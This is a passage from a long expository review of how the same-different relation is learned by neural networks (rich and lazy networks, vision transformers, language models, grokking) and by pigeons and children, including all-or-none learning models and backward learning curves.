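- For (0.3, 0.7) and (−0.5, 0.2), the sums are 1 and −0.3. The score is 0.7 − 13 = −12.3, so the answer is "different".

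When the items are identical, the opposed units always cancel, and the network is right. When two random items differ, it is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and 99% for ρ = 100. The opposed weights therefore have to be much stronger than the parallel ones. The hand-made network also compares only the sum of each item's values, so it would wrongly classify (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) as the same. A trained network has many more hidden units, which can compare the items in other ways.

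Training produced the same structure in rich networks. Their hidden weights became almost exactly parallel or opposed, and the opposed ones generally had more influence on the output. Lazy networks did not develop this structure. Tong and Pehlevan also prove that, in a simplified network with unlimited training items, parallel and opposed weights separate same pairs from different pairs by the widest average margin.

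A network can be "conceptual" in their sense and still make graded comparisons. The hand-made network's score changes smoothly as the items move apart, and it answers "same" whenever |S₁ − S₂| is less than 1/ρ of |S₁ + S₂|. The larger the sums, the more the items can differ and still count as the same, much as in Weber's law. This comparison works for nearly any pair of items.

### How many items a network needs

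For a rich network with at least three training items, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the accuracy on new items as:

accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 1/2 Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. For L = 3, the fraction under the root is 12/14.84, or 0.81. Its square root is 0.90, and Φ(0.90) is 0.82, which gives an accuracy of 0.91. The estimate rises quickly with more items:

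| Training items (L) | Estimated accuracy on new items |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 (from a separate calculation) |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | above 0.999 |

The formula makes sense if half the test pairs are same pairs and the network always gets those right. Φ is then its accuracy on the different pairs. The derivation relies on a simplified picture of training, but simulations closely matched its result. The simulations also confirmed that n, which does not appear in the formula, made no difference to rich networks. The estimate concerns the number of distinct items, not the number of trials. Five items make only 25 ordered pairs, and a network can train on them many times.

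Lazy networks can't form parallel and opposed weights, so they have to rely on statistical differences between same and different pairs. For example, S₁ + S₂ has twice the variance when the items are identical. Tong and Pehlevan prove that for a very wide lazy network, the error on new items falls at least as fast as e^(−L/n²), apart from constant factors, where L is the number of training items and n is the length of the item vectors. The number of training items needed may therefore grow with the square of n, so doubling the vector length could require four times as many items. This is a worst case, but the simulations were consistent with it.

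The researchers also added noise to every item. With enough training items, rich networks came close to the best accuracy any observer could achieve on new items, while lazier networks tended to level off below it.

Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks, since they need long training and remain sensitive to irrelevant details, while humans and perhaps language-trained apes may resemble rich ones. They present this as speculation and say it is unclear how to measure richness in a living brain. Set-size functions can't show which kind of network an animal resembles, because transfer rises with the number of items in both kinds, and photographs are not comparable to random vectors. Recordings from pigeons' brains would be more informative. If cells came to distinguish same pairs from different pairs during training, that would be evidence against the comparison with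 lazy networks.

### The same theory with images

Tong and Pehlevan next gave their network images, without adding any components designed for vision. In one test, each image contained two blocks of random on-off squares. In another, it contained two shapes, each made of five joined squares, and a rotated copy of a shape counted as the same. Richer networks learned both tasks from fewer patterns or shapes. Enlarging the blank background did not affect the richest network's accuracy in the first test and reduced it somewhat in the second, while lazier networks lost more accuracy in both.

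The third test used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Two photographs counted as the same if they belonged to the same category, and the test categories did not appear in training. The network received features that another network, pretrained on different photographs, had extracted from the images. Richer networks again tended to do better, but the richest did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it fitted the training photographs too closely. If so, richness doesn't always help a network learn the relation, because a network that can reshape its representations freely can also fit them to surface details when the images are complex and the examples few.

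### Convolutional networks and meta-learning

Many of the doubts about whether networks can learn sameness came from studies of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. These networks were very good at naming objects, but Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found that they had difficulty judging whether two shapes in an image were the same. Stabinger and colleagues (2021) again reported severe shortcomings. Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that such networks could do well on images like those in training but did much worse on different types of shapes.

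In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Max Gupta and colleagues tested convolutional networks on ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. After ordinary training on all ten, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly scored about 50% on new images. The few exceptions included the two-layer network's scores of 99% on one type of shape and 80% on another.

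The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which rewards a network for learning in a way that carries over to other examples. They trained the network in short episodes, each with one type of shape. In each episode, a copy of the network practised on 4 to 10 labelled images and then judged three others. Training then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the same practice would lead to better judgements on those three. Sameness always helps in judging the new images, but a surface detail of the practice images is unlikely to.

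After meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of all ten types of shape, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most. Gupta and colleagues then left each type out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten types. It was lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but still higher than that of the much larger networks Puebla and Bowers had tested, which were at chance on lines.

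This shows that the architecture was not the obstacle, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Each test episode includes a few labelled practice images of the new type of shape, which makes the test easier than pure transfer. Also, other researchers had trained convolutional networks to do well on familiar types of shape, so the near-chance scores after ordinary training may be partly due to Gupta and colleagues' settings.

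### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Newer kinds of network have largely overcome the difficulty with images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through components called attention heads. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, took transformers already pretrained on large image collections and trained them further on 6,400 images of coloured shapes. Two types of pretrained transformer scored at least 97% on held-out images in both the same-different task and a form of relational matching.

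Pretraining mattered a great deal. When the training images paired each shape with only a few colours, a transformer that started from random weights scored 76.5% on same-different images and 50% on relational matching. The researchers then added two training signals, one that encouraged the network to store shape and colour separately and one that encouraged it to examine each object before comparing them. Either signal raised same-different accuracy to about 94%. Relational matching reached 94% only with both signals, and fell to 77% when shapes appeared in new colours. A network can therefore miss the relation because it represents the objects badly, compares them badly, or both.

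The successful pretrained transformers already worked in these two stages. To test how general their comparison was, Lepori and colleagues replaced the internal code for colour or shape in both objects with a new vector. A fully abstract comparison should work with any vector. The network's output was usually correct when the new vectors were sums of familiar codes, less often when they were blends of them, and not at all when they were random. The comparison therefore generalised beyond the training items but not to arbitrary content, as the graded account predicts.

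The network represented the result of the comparison more abstractly. In relational matching, the researchers found one pattern of activity for "same" and another for "different", whatever the objects were. Adding the "different" pattern to the network's fifth-layer activity for a same pair reliably made it treat the pair as different. Adding the pattern for the relation a pair already had produced little change.

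Some multimodal models, which take both images and text, now match relations too. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two images with a shared pattern, such as small-large-small, and gave both the same made-up name. The model then chose which of two other images the name applied to. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other had the original objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image with the same pattern every time. Two smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, chose it 43% and 32% of the time, rising to 100% and 83% when they reasoned step by step in writing.

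These figures measure preference, since neither choice is strictly wrong. They are more comparable to the adults' choice between BB and AC after seeing AA than to a pigeon's accuracy. Even the strongest models do not always choose the relation when it is harder, and GPT-5.4 chose it 82.5% of the time with patterns based on numerical equality.

At the strongest level tested, random variation in the objects' colour and size also lowered one large open model's preference for the relation from about 100% to 92%, and a smaller one's from about 75% to 50%. Adding objects usually raised the preference. In one model it rose from 10% with two objects to 83% with twenty. Pigeons and baboons also do better with displays of many objects.

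Minegishi and colleagues found that early layers mostly grouped the images by their objects, while later layers in the more successful models grouped them by relation. This resembles the child in the previous model of relational matching, who gives some weight to both shape and the relation. A network that chooses the familiar objects may still represent the relation. Writing out its reasoning seems to give a model another way to find the relation. Switching off three attention heads reduced one model's direct answers to chance, but the model still chose the relation every time when it reasoned in writing.

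### Swapping a variable inside a network

Accuracy can't show whether a network computes a separate variable for "these two are the same", but researchers can look for one by changing the network's internal activity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a small network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. It tested the hypothesis that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

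Suppose the network receives the pairs AB and CD. The items differ in both pairs, so the relations match and the answer is "yes". The experimenter also runs the network on EE and FG, and copies into the original run only the activity thought to represent the judgement about the first pair. If the hypothesis is right, the network should act as if the items were the same in its first pair and different in its second, and answer "no". The proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect measures how well the hypothesis fits, and guessing would give about 50%.

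The method searches for a combination of directions in the hidden activity that behaves like the variable, since the variable need not occupy particular units. The best fit in the first hidden layer was 100%. When the researchers restricted the search to groups of whole units, the best fit was about 73%. They also tested whether the supposed judgement was only a record of the items, from which later layers worked out the answer. Attempts to extract the identity of the first item from it did no better than chance. In a language model that judged whether one word implied another, however, the apparent variable for the relation was almost entirely a record of the two words.

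A flexible enough search might find a variable in any network. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks. It failed in small ones and began to succeed only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the search use complex nonlinear transformations of the activity as well as simple rotations, and more than 80% of swaps then had the predicted effect even in an untrained network. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a search can match any network to any algorithm that solves its task.

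A narrower version of the original finding still holds despite this criticism. A simple rotation found the variable in the trained network but not in small untrained ones, so training must have organised the activity in that way. But calling the result a symbolic procedure assumes that networks store information in straight directions. Without this or a similar restriction, passing the test would not be evidence that a network uses any particular procedure.

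### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Large language models can complete the same ABA and ABB patterns that researchers have used with infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama3-70B two complete examples made of random words or word parts, followed by an unfinished third. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

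Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that act in turn by moving activity between prompts. The first group marks each item by its role in the pattern, as A or B. The second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the item that has that role in the unfinished example. Switching off the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of a correct answer to zero, while switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all were off. The first two groups still carried some information about the particular items, so the roles were not perfectly abstract, and Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate.

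In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB examples, then added that difference to new examples. What they call the flip rate is how often this made the network switch to the answer for the other pattern.

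Variety in training made the biggest difference. The flip rate was near zero after 200 different training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. It also rose with vocabulary size, from 0% with 50 words to 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate for the 100-word vocabulary from 5% to 95%.

Good accuracy did not guarantee a high flip rate. In one experiment, some words appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When every word had a fixed role, networks were still nearly perfect on ordinary tests, but the flip rate was close to zero. When the researchers reversed the roles, these networks failed if they had a vocabulary of 100 words but passed if they had a larger one.

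The architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention heads had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach its best accuracy. Training time also mattered. With 50 or 100 words, networks first reached high accuracy without the symbol-like mechanism, and the flip rate rose sharply much later in training.

These experiments did not test transfer to untrained words, because the test words came from the training vocabulary and only their combinations were new. The problem that Marcus identified would still arise with an entirely untrained word. The tests of Llama3-70B did not test transfer either, because most of the test items were almost certainly in its training data.

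### What an internal variable would mean for the two accounts

This work gives some support to the symbolic account. Several networks that generalise well have internal states that behave like variables, and changing those states changes the answer as it would in a symbolic procedure. But, like the networks in the previous section, they acquired these states through training, without the innate machinery that Marcus thought necessary. The importance of variety in training and the remaining traces of particular items also fit the graded account.

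The swap tests don't show that the variables are discrete, because they replace one full value with another and the items are nearly always identical or clearly different. Suppose the network's variable is a continuous measure of how much two items differ, and a later layer compares it with a threshold. Replacing a value of zero with a large one would change the answer just as replacing "same" with "different" would. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the items gradually less alike and recording the variable at each step. A discrete variable should jump from one value to the other, while a continuous one should keep changing even when the network's answer stays the same.

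## How can all-or-none learning be seen in the data?

Researchers can inspect a network's internal activity at any point in training, but for a child or a pigeon they usually have only a list of right and wrong answers. In the early 1960s, psychologists worked out what such a list should look like if learning happens in a single step. Their model describes how accuracy changes during training, not the form of the learner's knowledge. Still, steady improvement from the first trial would be hard to explain if the learner simply discovered a rule all at once.

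### One step or many

The simplest all-or-none model is the one-element model, which Bower (1961) applied to memorising in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*. At any time, the learner either has learned the right response or has not. Before learning, the learner has a chance p of responding correctly on every trial, and each trial has the same chance c of producing learning. After learning, the learner is always right.

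The model's main prediction is that, on the trials before a learner's last error, accuracy should be no higher at the end than at the start. Someone who makes an error on trial 30 had not learned by then, so the chance of a correct response was p on every earlier trial. The responses before the last error should also behave like tosses of a biased coin, with a correct response equally likely after a correct response and after an error.

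In an incremental model, every trial makes the learner a little more likely to answer correctly. In the simplest version, each trial reduces the chance of error by a fixed proportion. Accuracy should then rise before the last error as well as after it.

A group's average accuracy can't distinguish these two models. In the one-element model, the chance of an error on trial n is:

(1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

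The incremental model gives the same formula for the error rate as the one-element model if each trial reduces the chance of error by a fraction c. Bower had 29 students learn whether each of ten pairs of consonants went with the number 1 or 2. They made an average of 1.45 errors per pair. The one-element model predicts (1 − p)/c errors per pair, where p is the chance of guessing correctly, so with p = 0.5, c is about 0.34. Both models predict that errors fall in a smooth curve, from 50% of first trials to 33% of second trials and 22% of third trials.

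The one-element and incremental models make different predictions about what follows an error. Suppose a student gets an item wrong on the fifth trial. In the one-element model, the error means the student had not yet learned the item. The student will get it wrong on the sixth trial only if they fail to learn it from the fifth (66%) and then guess wrong (50%), so the chance of another error is 33%. In the incremental model, five trials of practice have reduced the chance of an error to 6%, whether or not the student got the fifth trial right.

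Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, examined the trials before the last error in Bower's data. By the seventh trial, the students were right 96% of the time overall, but still only about half the time on items they had not yet learned. A chi-square test measures how far accuracy differs from a constant level. If the true level is constant, chi-square averages about its degrees of freedom (df), here the number of trials compared minus one. For Bower's data it was 0.97 with 6 df, so accuracy showed no sign of improving before the last error.

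Memorising which number goes with which letters does not require judging sameness, and the all-or-none model fits some of these memorising tasks better than others. Jamison and colleagues, in *Learning and the Structure of Information*, report that it fits much better than the incremental model when there are two possible responses, but that its advantage is smaller when there are more.

### Lining up the learners

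The same averaging problem affects experiments with many learners. Smith and Ell (2015) demonstrated this in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* by simulating 50 learners who each completed 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner's true accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% at a single block. The jump came at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The group's average curve rose smoothly, although no learner improved gradually.

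A backward learning curve avoids this problem. The experimenter lines up the learners at the point where each reached criterion, then averages their accuracy one block before that point, two blocks before, and so on. When Smith and Ell did this with their simulated learners, the jump reappeared.

But lining up learners can also create a jump where none exists. Suppose the criterion is the first block with at least five correct responses out of six, and a pigeon's true accuracy is a constant 75%. Every block before criterion must then have four or fewer correct responses, and such blocks average 59%. The criterion block must have five or six, and such blocks average 89%. The backward curve therefore shows a sudden gain of 30 percentage points, even though the pigeon's true accuracy never changed.

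The solution is to require a long run of good performance and to look at many blocks on either side of it, since a learner can't keep scoring high by chance for long. Smith and Ell used simulations with known true accuracies to estimate how much selection would distort results under a demanding criterion. They then applied the method to two experiments in which people sorted pictures into two categories. In one, the pictures showed stripes that varied in width and angle, and a simple rule separated the categories. People averaged 56% correct before criterion and 97% after it, and most of the change, 40 percentage points, came between one block of six trials and the next. The other experiment used rectangles that varied in size and in how densely they were filled, and people went from 55% to 96%. The simulations showed that selection could explain almost none of this change.

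Smith and Ell also tested ALCOVE, a computer model that sorts items by their similarity to remembered examples and learns by small adjustments. With the settings that best fitted the human data, its backward curve appeared to leap at criterion. But when they switched off its learning just before the leap and ran it for another 100 blocks, it was already over 90% correct. COVIS, a model that tests explicit rules but adjusts its category boundary gradually, also failed to produce a real leap as large as the human one.

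Smith and Ell conclude that models that learn by small adjustments cannot explain how people discover rules. Their results support this for the two models they tested, but some neural networks trained by small adjustments improve suddenly. The human data are good evidence that adults can learn a rule all at once. But the rule concerned a feature of a single picture, so these experiments don't show that people learn the relation between two items the same way.

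### First-graders judging whether sets are the same

Suppes and Ginsberg tested same-different learning in 48 first-graders. On each trial, a child saw two sets of one to three elements and pressed one button if the sets were "the same" and another if they were "not the same". Each child had 56 trials, half with identical sets, and was given the correct answer after each response. No display appeared twice for the same child, so memorising the answers would not help. Suppes and Ginsberg counted a child as having learned the task after 16 correct responses in a row, and ignored any later errors. Thirty-eight children met this criterion.

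Before the last error, the children were right 80.3% of the time. The one-element model makes several predictions about these trials:

| Prediction | Result | Chi-square | df | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is constant over blocks of four trials | No reliable change | 4.95 | 9 | above 0.80 |
| The previous response makes no difference | 81% correct after a correct response, 85% after an error | 1.78 | 1 | above 0.10 |
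| The number correct in a block of four varies as in coin tossing | More blocks than expected with exactly three correct | 5.99 | 2 | 0.05 |
| All the children have the same chance c of learning | The trials on which last errors occurred fit poorly | 26.71 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The first two results support the model and the third is borderline. The fourth counts only against the assumption that all children learn at the same rate, because accuracy before the last error can be flat even if some children learn faster than others. Suppes and Ginsberg improved the fit by choosing the value of c that best matched the timing of the last errors, but it was still poor (p about 0.02).

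The flat accuracy is weaker evidence for all-or-none learning than it first appears. A child who presses buttons at random will be right 50% of the time, so children who were right 80% of the time could already do most of the task. The jump in the model is from 80% to 100%, and gradual improvement over such a short range is hard to detect. If accuracy had risen steadily from 75% to 85% before the last error, a test with about this much data would have missed the change roughly two times in three.

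The high starting level also makes the criterion easier to meet by chance. A child who is right 80.3% of the time will give 16 correct responses in a row about 3% of the time from any given starting point (0.803¹⁶ = 0.03). But 56 trials contain many starting points, so a child who stayed at this level throughout would have about a 25% chance of meeting the criterion at some point. If none of the 48 children had improved, we would expect about 12 to pass. Since 38 passed, most of them probably improved, but some of the apparent jumps may have been lucky runs.

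### What were the children learning?

A later article, Suppes (1966), *Mathematical Concept Formation in Children*, gives details that help explain the 80%. There were four kinds of pair. If letters stand for the elements, the two sets could match in the same order (ab and ab), match in a different order (ab and ba), have the same number of elements without matching (ab and ac), or differ in number (ab and c). The correct answer for ab and ba was "the same", because order doesn't matter in a mathematical set, but a six-year-old could reasonably think they are different.

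If the four kinds were equally common, a child who got only the reordered pairs wrong would score 75%, and one who guessed on those pairs would score 87.5%. The observed 80% is between the two. This explanation also fits the borderline result in the table. If nearly all the errors came from one kind of pair, and the experimenters spread the four kinds evenly over the trials, blocks of four trials with exactly three correct responses should be especially common. There were 112 such blocks out of 231, compared with the 94 expected under the model. The slightly higher accuracy after errors also fits, because a hard pair would usually be followed by an easier one.

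Another group of 24 children in the same experiment shows that children could have trouble with the reordered pairs in particular. They first learned a version of the task in which order mattered, so that ab and ba were "not the same". They then switched to the version in which order did not matter, and did worse than children who had started with it. Suppes found that they did worse only on the reordered pairs, the only kind for which the correct answer had changed. They did slightly better on the other kinds.

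The experiment may therefore have measured how children learn that order doesn't matter, rather than how they learn to judge sameness. They had probably known the words "same" and "not the same" for years. A child could learn the convention about order in one step and still judge the elements with a graded comparison. To test this, an experimenter would need to measure accuracy before the last error for each kind of pair, in enough children to give a clear curve.

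### A rise just before the last error

Suppes and Ginsberg noticed that their test of flatness could miss real improvement. Suppose every child improves before the last error, but some reach it in 12 trials and others in 50. On trials 9 to 12, the fast children are near the end of their improvement and the slow ones are near the beginning. Averaging them raises accuracy in the early blocks and makes the curve look flatter.

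They therefore divided each child's trials before the last error into quarters and averaged each quarter across children. Psychologists call the result a Vincent curve. It compares fast and slow learners when they are the same fraction of the way to their last error. Under the one-element model, this curve should also be flat.

Six of ten Vincent curves from several experiments were reliably not flat. One came from rats that had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contained food. In the earlier test, these rats had shown no sign of improvement before the last error. On the new curve, they were right about half the time in the first two quarters, 57% of the time in the third and 72% in the last. In most of the experiments, accuracy stayed fairly level for the first half or more of the trials and then rose towards the end.

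The same-different task was narrowly one of the exceptions (chi-square = 7.66, 3 df, p of about 0.054). The children's accuracy was 83% in the first quarter, 78% in the second and 89% in the last. Suppes and Ginsberg say the curve had the same shape as the others, and suggest that the change was not significant because the children started so close to 100%. At most, this experiment shows that accuracy was roughly flat for most of the trials before the last error and may have risen near the end.

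A late rise doesn't fit the simplest incremental model either. Suppes and Ginsberg proved that if each trial adds a constant amount of improvement, accuracy cannot rise faster and faster before the last error. They proposed a compromise in which the learner has two things to learn, each of them all-or-none, and one of them, chosen at random, determines the response on each trial. A learner who starts by guessing between two buttons goes from 50% correct to 75% after learning the first thing, and to 100% after learning the second. If the second usually takes less time to learn than the first, most of the improvement will appear late.

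In this model, whether learning is sudden or gradual depends partly on the number of steps. Bower explains that the one-element model belongs to a family of theories in which a learner samples small parts of a situation and attaches each part to a response. Accuracy can take only a few values if there are one or two parts, but it rises almost smoothly if there are many, because each step is small. A graded account of same-different learning could work like this if the learner picked up one feature of the pictures after another.

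Suppes describes a second experiment that also involved sameness, in which seven- and eight-year-olds in Brussels saw a row of three figures, two identical and one different. They had to choose which of three patterns of dots and dashes below the row had its dot in the same position as the odd figure. Among the 25 children who reached 18 consecutive correct responses, accuracy before the last error was nearly flat, with a slight rise towards the end.

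These children also took longer to respond in the last third of the trials before they learned the task. Suppes reports similar slowing in an experiment with college students. Something was apparently changing before accuracy did, which a single-step model does not predict. The children might have been testing a new idea. But the Brussels task had two parts, finding the odd figure and working out what the dots meant. Children of that age can usually spot an odd figure easily, so the step probably came from working out what the dots meant.

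### Pigeons matching colours

The model has also fit data from pigeons in matching-to-sample well. Rodewald (1974), in *All-or-None Acquisition in Matching-to-Sample and a Test of Two Models*, trained three birds with three colours. After a pigeon pecked the coloured sample 40 times, two side keys lit up, one in the matching colour. A correct choice earned three seconds of access to grain.

The birds showed no evidence of learning before they reached their final level of accuracy. Each response was independent of the one before, and the number of errors in each block of four trials varied as in coin tossing. Rodewald also found that Bower's model fitted finer details of the data better than a gradual model by Bush and Sternberg. These details included the lengths of runs of errors and how often the birds alternated between correct and incorrect choices.

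The result suggests that the pigeons did not learn the three colours separately. If a bird had learned "red goes with red" and "green goes with green" at different times, its overall accuracy should have risen in steps. When Rodewald introduced a new colour, accuracy fell only briefly. The birds may have applied a general way of matching once they got used to the colour, or they may have learned the new colour quickly from food rewards.

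A bird could learn a general way of matching without a concept of sameness, because it only needs to recognise the sample, and it might discover that procedure suddenly. The model comparison is also limited, because finding that one gradual model fits the data less well doesn't rule out others, and three pigeons are too few to show that most birds learn this way.

Other pigeons seem to have learned matching only partially. In the sample-pecking experiment described earlier, some birds learned whole displays and others learned to match any picture. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes a group in between, which showed moderate amounts of both kinds of learning, and suggests that pigeons can learn in both ways at the same time. If this is true of individual birds and not just of the group average, an all-or-none model of matching is too simple.

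### Abrupt learning in other tasks

Many of the best individual learning curves come from experiments that did not test sameness. *The learning curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) examined conditioning experiments in which pigeons learned to peck a lit key, rabbits learned to blink at a signal, and rats and mice learned their way around mazes. The group curves rose smoothly, but most individual animals changed abruptly, often in something close to a single step. It concluded that the familiar gradual learning curve was largely a product of averaging across animals.

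Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion of fitting a separate curve to each animal. The rats in this study learned to approach a food tray at a signal. Many started responding only after a delay, but their response rate then rose relatively gradually. Harris found that a model with steadily growing strength and a threshold fitted each rat's record just as well. In this model, as in the threshold model from the first section, learning can begin well before it shows in behaviour.

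Newer experiments also show that individual learning is often fast but not necessarily all-or-none. Monkeys in *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* learned which hand to use for each picture, and usually went from a mixture of right and wrong choices to near-perfect performance in almost a single step. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, most changes in the accuracy of 20 rodents took place within 10 to 20 trials, and some were faster. But several animals later did worse for a while before improving again. The one-element model doesn't allow this, because it assumes that learners never leave the learned state.

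These results make it more plausible that smooth set-size functions hide sudden improvements in individual animals. They don't show that this happened, since learning to peck a lit key or turn right in a maze may be quite different from learning to compare two pictures.

Sudden changes can also occur in people who already know what sameness is. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study by Donner and Hardy of about 25,000 users of a training website, who had each practised a task more than 500 times. One of the four tasks was to decide whether each symbol in a stream matched the one before it. The average curve for every task was smooth, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals, depending on the task. The other individuals' records included one or more sudden changes.

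The people in the matching task presumably understood from the start what it meant for two symbols to match, so their sudden changes must have come from something else, such as a better way of remembering the last symbol or preparing the next response. A pigeon or a child could also improve suddenly for such reasons, long after acquiring whatever representation of sameness it uses.

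## Which signatures can tell a rule from a graded representation?

A sudden rise in accuracy is only one possible sign of a rule. The table gives each account's predictions for six measures. These predictions come from the simplest version of each account, before its defenders add lapses of attention, misperceived items or shifting thresholds.

| Measure | Symbolic account | Graded account |
|---|---|---|
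| Shape of the individual learning curve | Flat, then one jump | Gradual rise |
| Transfer on the first trial with a new item | Equal to accuracy on training items | Lower, unless training covered the features that matter |
| Dependence on training variety | None once the learner has the rule | Transfer improves a little with each increase |
| Dependence on how different the items are | "Different" for every difference the learner can see | "Different" more often as the difference grows |
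| Spread between individuals | Two clusters, one with the rule and one without | One cluster or a continuous spread |
| Errors on "same" against "different" | Equally common, if they come from lapses | Mostly on different pairs that look alike, with the balance set by the threshold |

### Sudden jumps from small steps

Smith and Ell argued that models that learn by small adjustments cannot reproduce the sudden improvements people make when they discover a rule. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, built a model that comes close to doing so. They first had 99 people watch clouds of moving, coloured dots and press one of two keys. At first, only the direction of movement predicted the right key. On the hardest trials, few dots moved together, and people were right only about 60% of the time. Partway through,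 colour began to predict the right key too, but people weren't told. Of the 99 people, 49 suddenly improved on the hardest trials, on average 130 trials after the change. To count as sudden, a person's improvement had to be steeper than any in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful.

The researchers then trained 99 very small networks on the same task. Each network had one input for movement and one for colour, and multiplied each by a weight and a second number, called a gate. A penalty during training pushed the gates towards zero. The same procedure adjusted the weights and gates slightly on every trial, yet 46 networks improved suddenly, after an average of 175 trials. These networks had started learning about colour within a few trials of its becoming useful, but the nearly closed colour gate kept that learning from affecting their choices until later.

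The network results do not fully explain the sudden improvement that Smith and Ell found. On the hardest trials, the networks that switched went from 66% to 86% correct between one block of 50 trials and the next, much like the people in the same study. Smith and Ell's learners gained 40 points between blocks of six trials.

A simpler case shows where the suddenness comes from. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. A network of this kind with one hidden layer learns separate patterns in its training data, such as the contrast between animals and plants. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a₀ is its strength in the network at the start, its strength in the network at time t is:

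a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the speed of learning. Growth is slow at first because the change in each layer's weights depends on the size of the other layer's weights, and both start near zero. With s = 1 and τ = 1, the formula gives these times:

| Strength at the start (a₀) | Time to reach 10% of final strength | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
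| 0.000001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.000000000001 | 12.7 | 2.2 |

The rise from 10% to 90% always takes 2.2 units of time, but the wait before it grows as the starting weights shrink. The full training curve therefore looks more and more like a flat line followed by a jump. A network with no hidden layer has the same rise time, but it reaches 10% almost at once, so its curve has no flat stretch at the start.

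*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same mathematics applies to many other networks, at least while their weights are small, because several common types of layer then follow nearly the same equation. These networks learn patterns one after another, with longer gaps when the starting weights are smaller. Each pattern produces a separate drop in error. When there are very many patterns, the drops merge into a smooth curve, so the same small-step training procedure can produce either result.

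A network can make progress before its error starts to fall. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove that a linear network with tiny starting weights first turns its internal directions towards those of the task. Its error stays at the initial level while this happens and falls only later.

The longest delays occur in grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and becomes accurate on other examples only much later. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained 20 networks to combine permutations (reorderings) of five objects. All 20 memorised the training set, which held 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, within 400 steps. Their accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at chance for tens of thousands of steps and then jumped. The median network reached 95% after 64,050 steps, the fastest after 27,600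 and the slowest after 160,500. During the delay, the networks' internal codes moved towards a small set of dimensions that the researchers had already calculated from the task. A network confined to those dimensions from the start needed only about 150 steps. However, every permutation had appeared in training, so the experiment did not test transfer to new items.

Grokking also occurs in tasks that involve comparing things. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) describe networks that judged whether one person was older, taller or heavier than another, or whether the two were equal. They measured how far each network violated the logic of the task, for example by failing to infer that A is older than C when A is older than B and B is older than C. Networks reached perfect accuracy once this measure fell below a certain level, although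 the boundary was not perfectly sharp. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the representations inside a grokking network change slowly but continuously, while the part that turns them into answers stays biased towards the training examples until the representations are good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the visible jump as a delayed readout of a slow internal change.

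A network can learn abruptly without memorising anything first. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examines this in transformers that receive fresh examples throughout training. Language models also develop induction heads, components that match the current word to an earlier occurrence and use what followed it to predict the next word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these emerge suddenly during training, as the model becomes much better at learning from its prompt.

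These networks show that performance can jump while the underlying change is continuous, so a sudden improvement in a pigeon's performance does not prove that the pigeon found a rule. Animals may still improve suddenly for different reasons than the networks do.

### Slow improvement from a rule

A discrete rule can also produce a smooth curve if, as the first section suggested, an animal only slowly comes to favour it over other habits. Suppose a pigeon has a perfect same-different rule and another habit that is right half the time. If it uses the rule on a fraction q of trials, its accuracy is:

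accuracy = 50% + q × 50%

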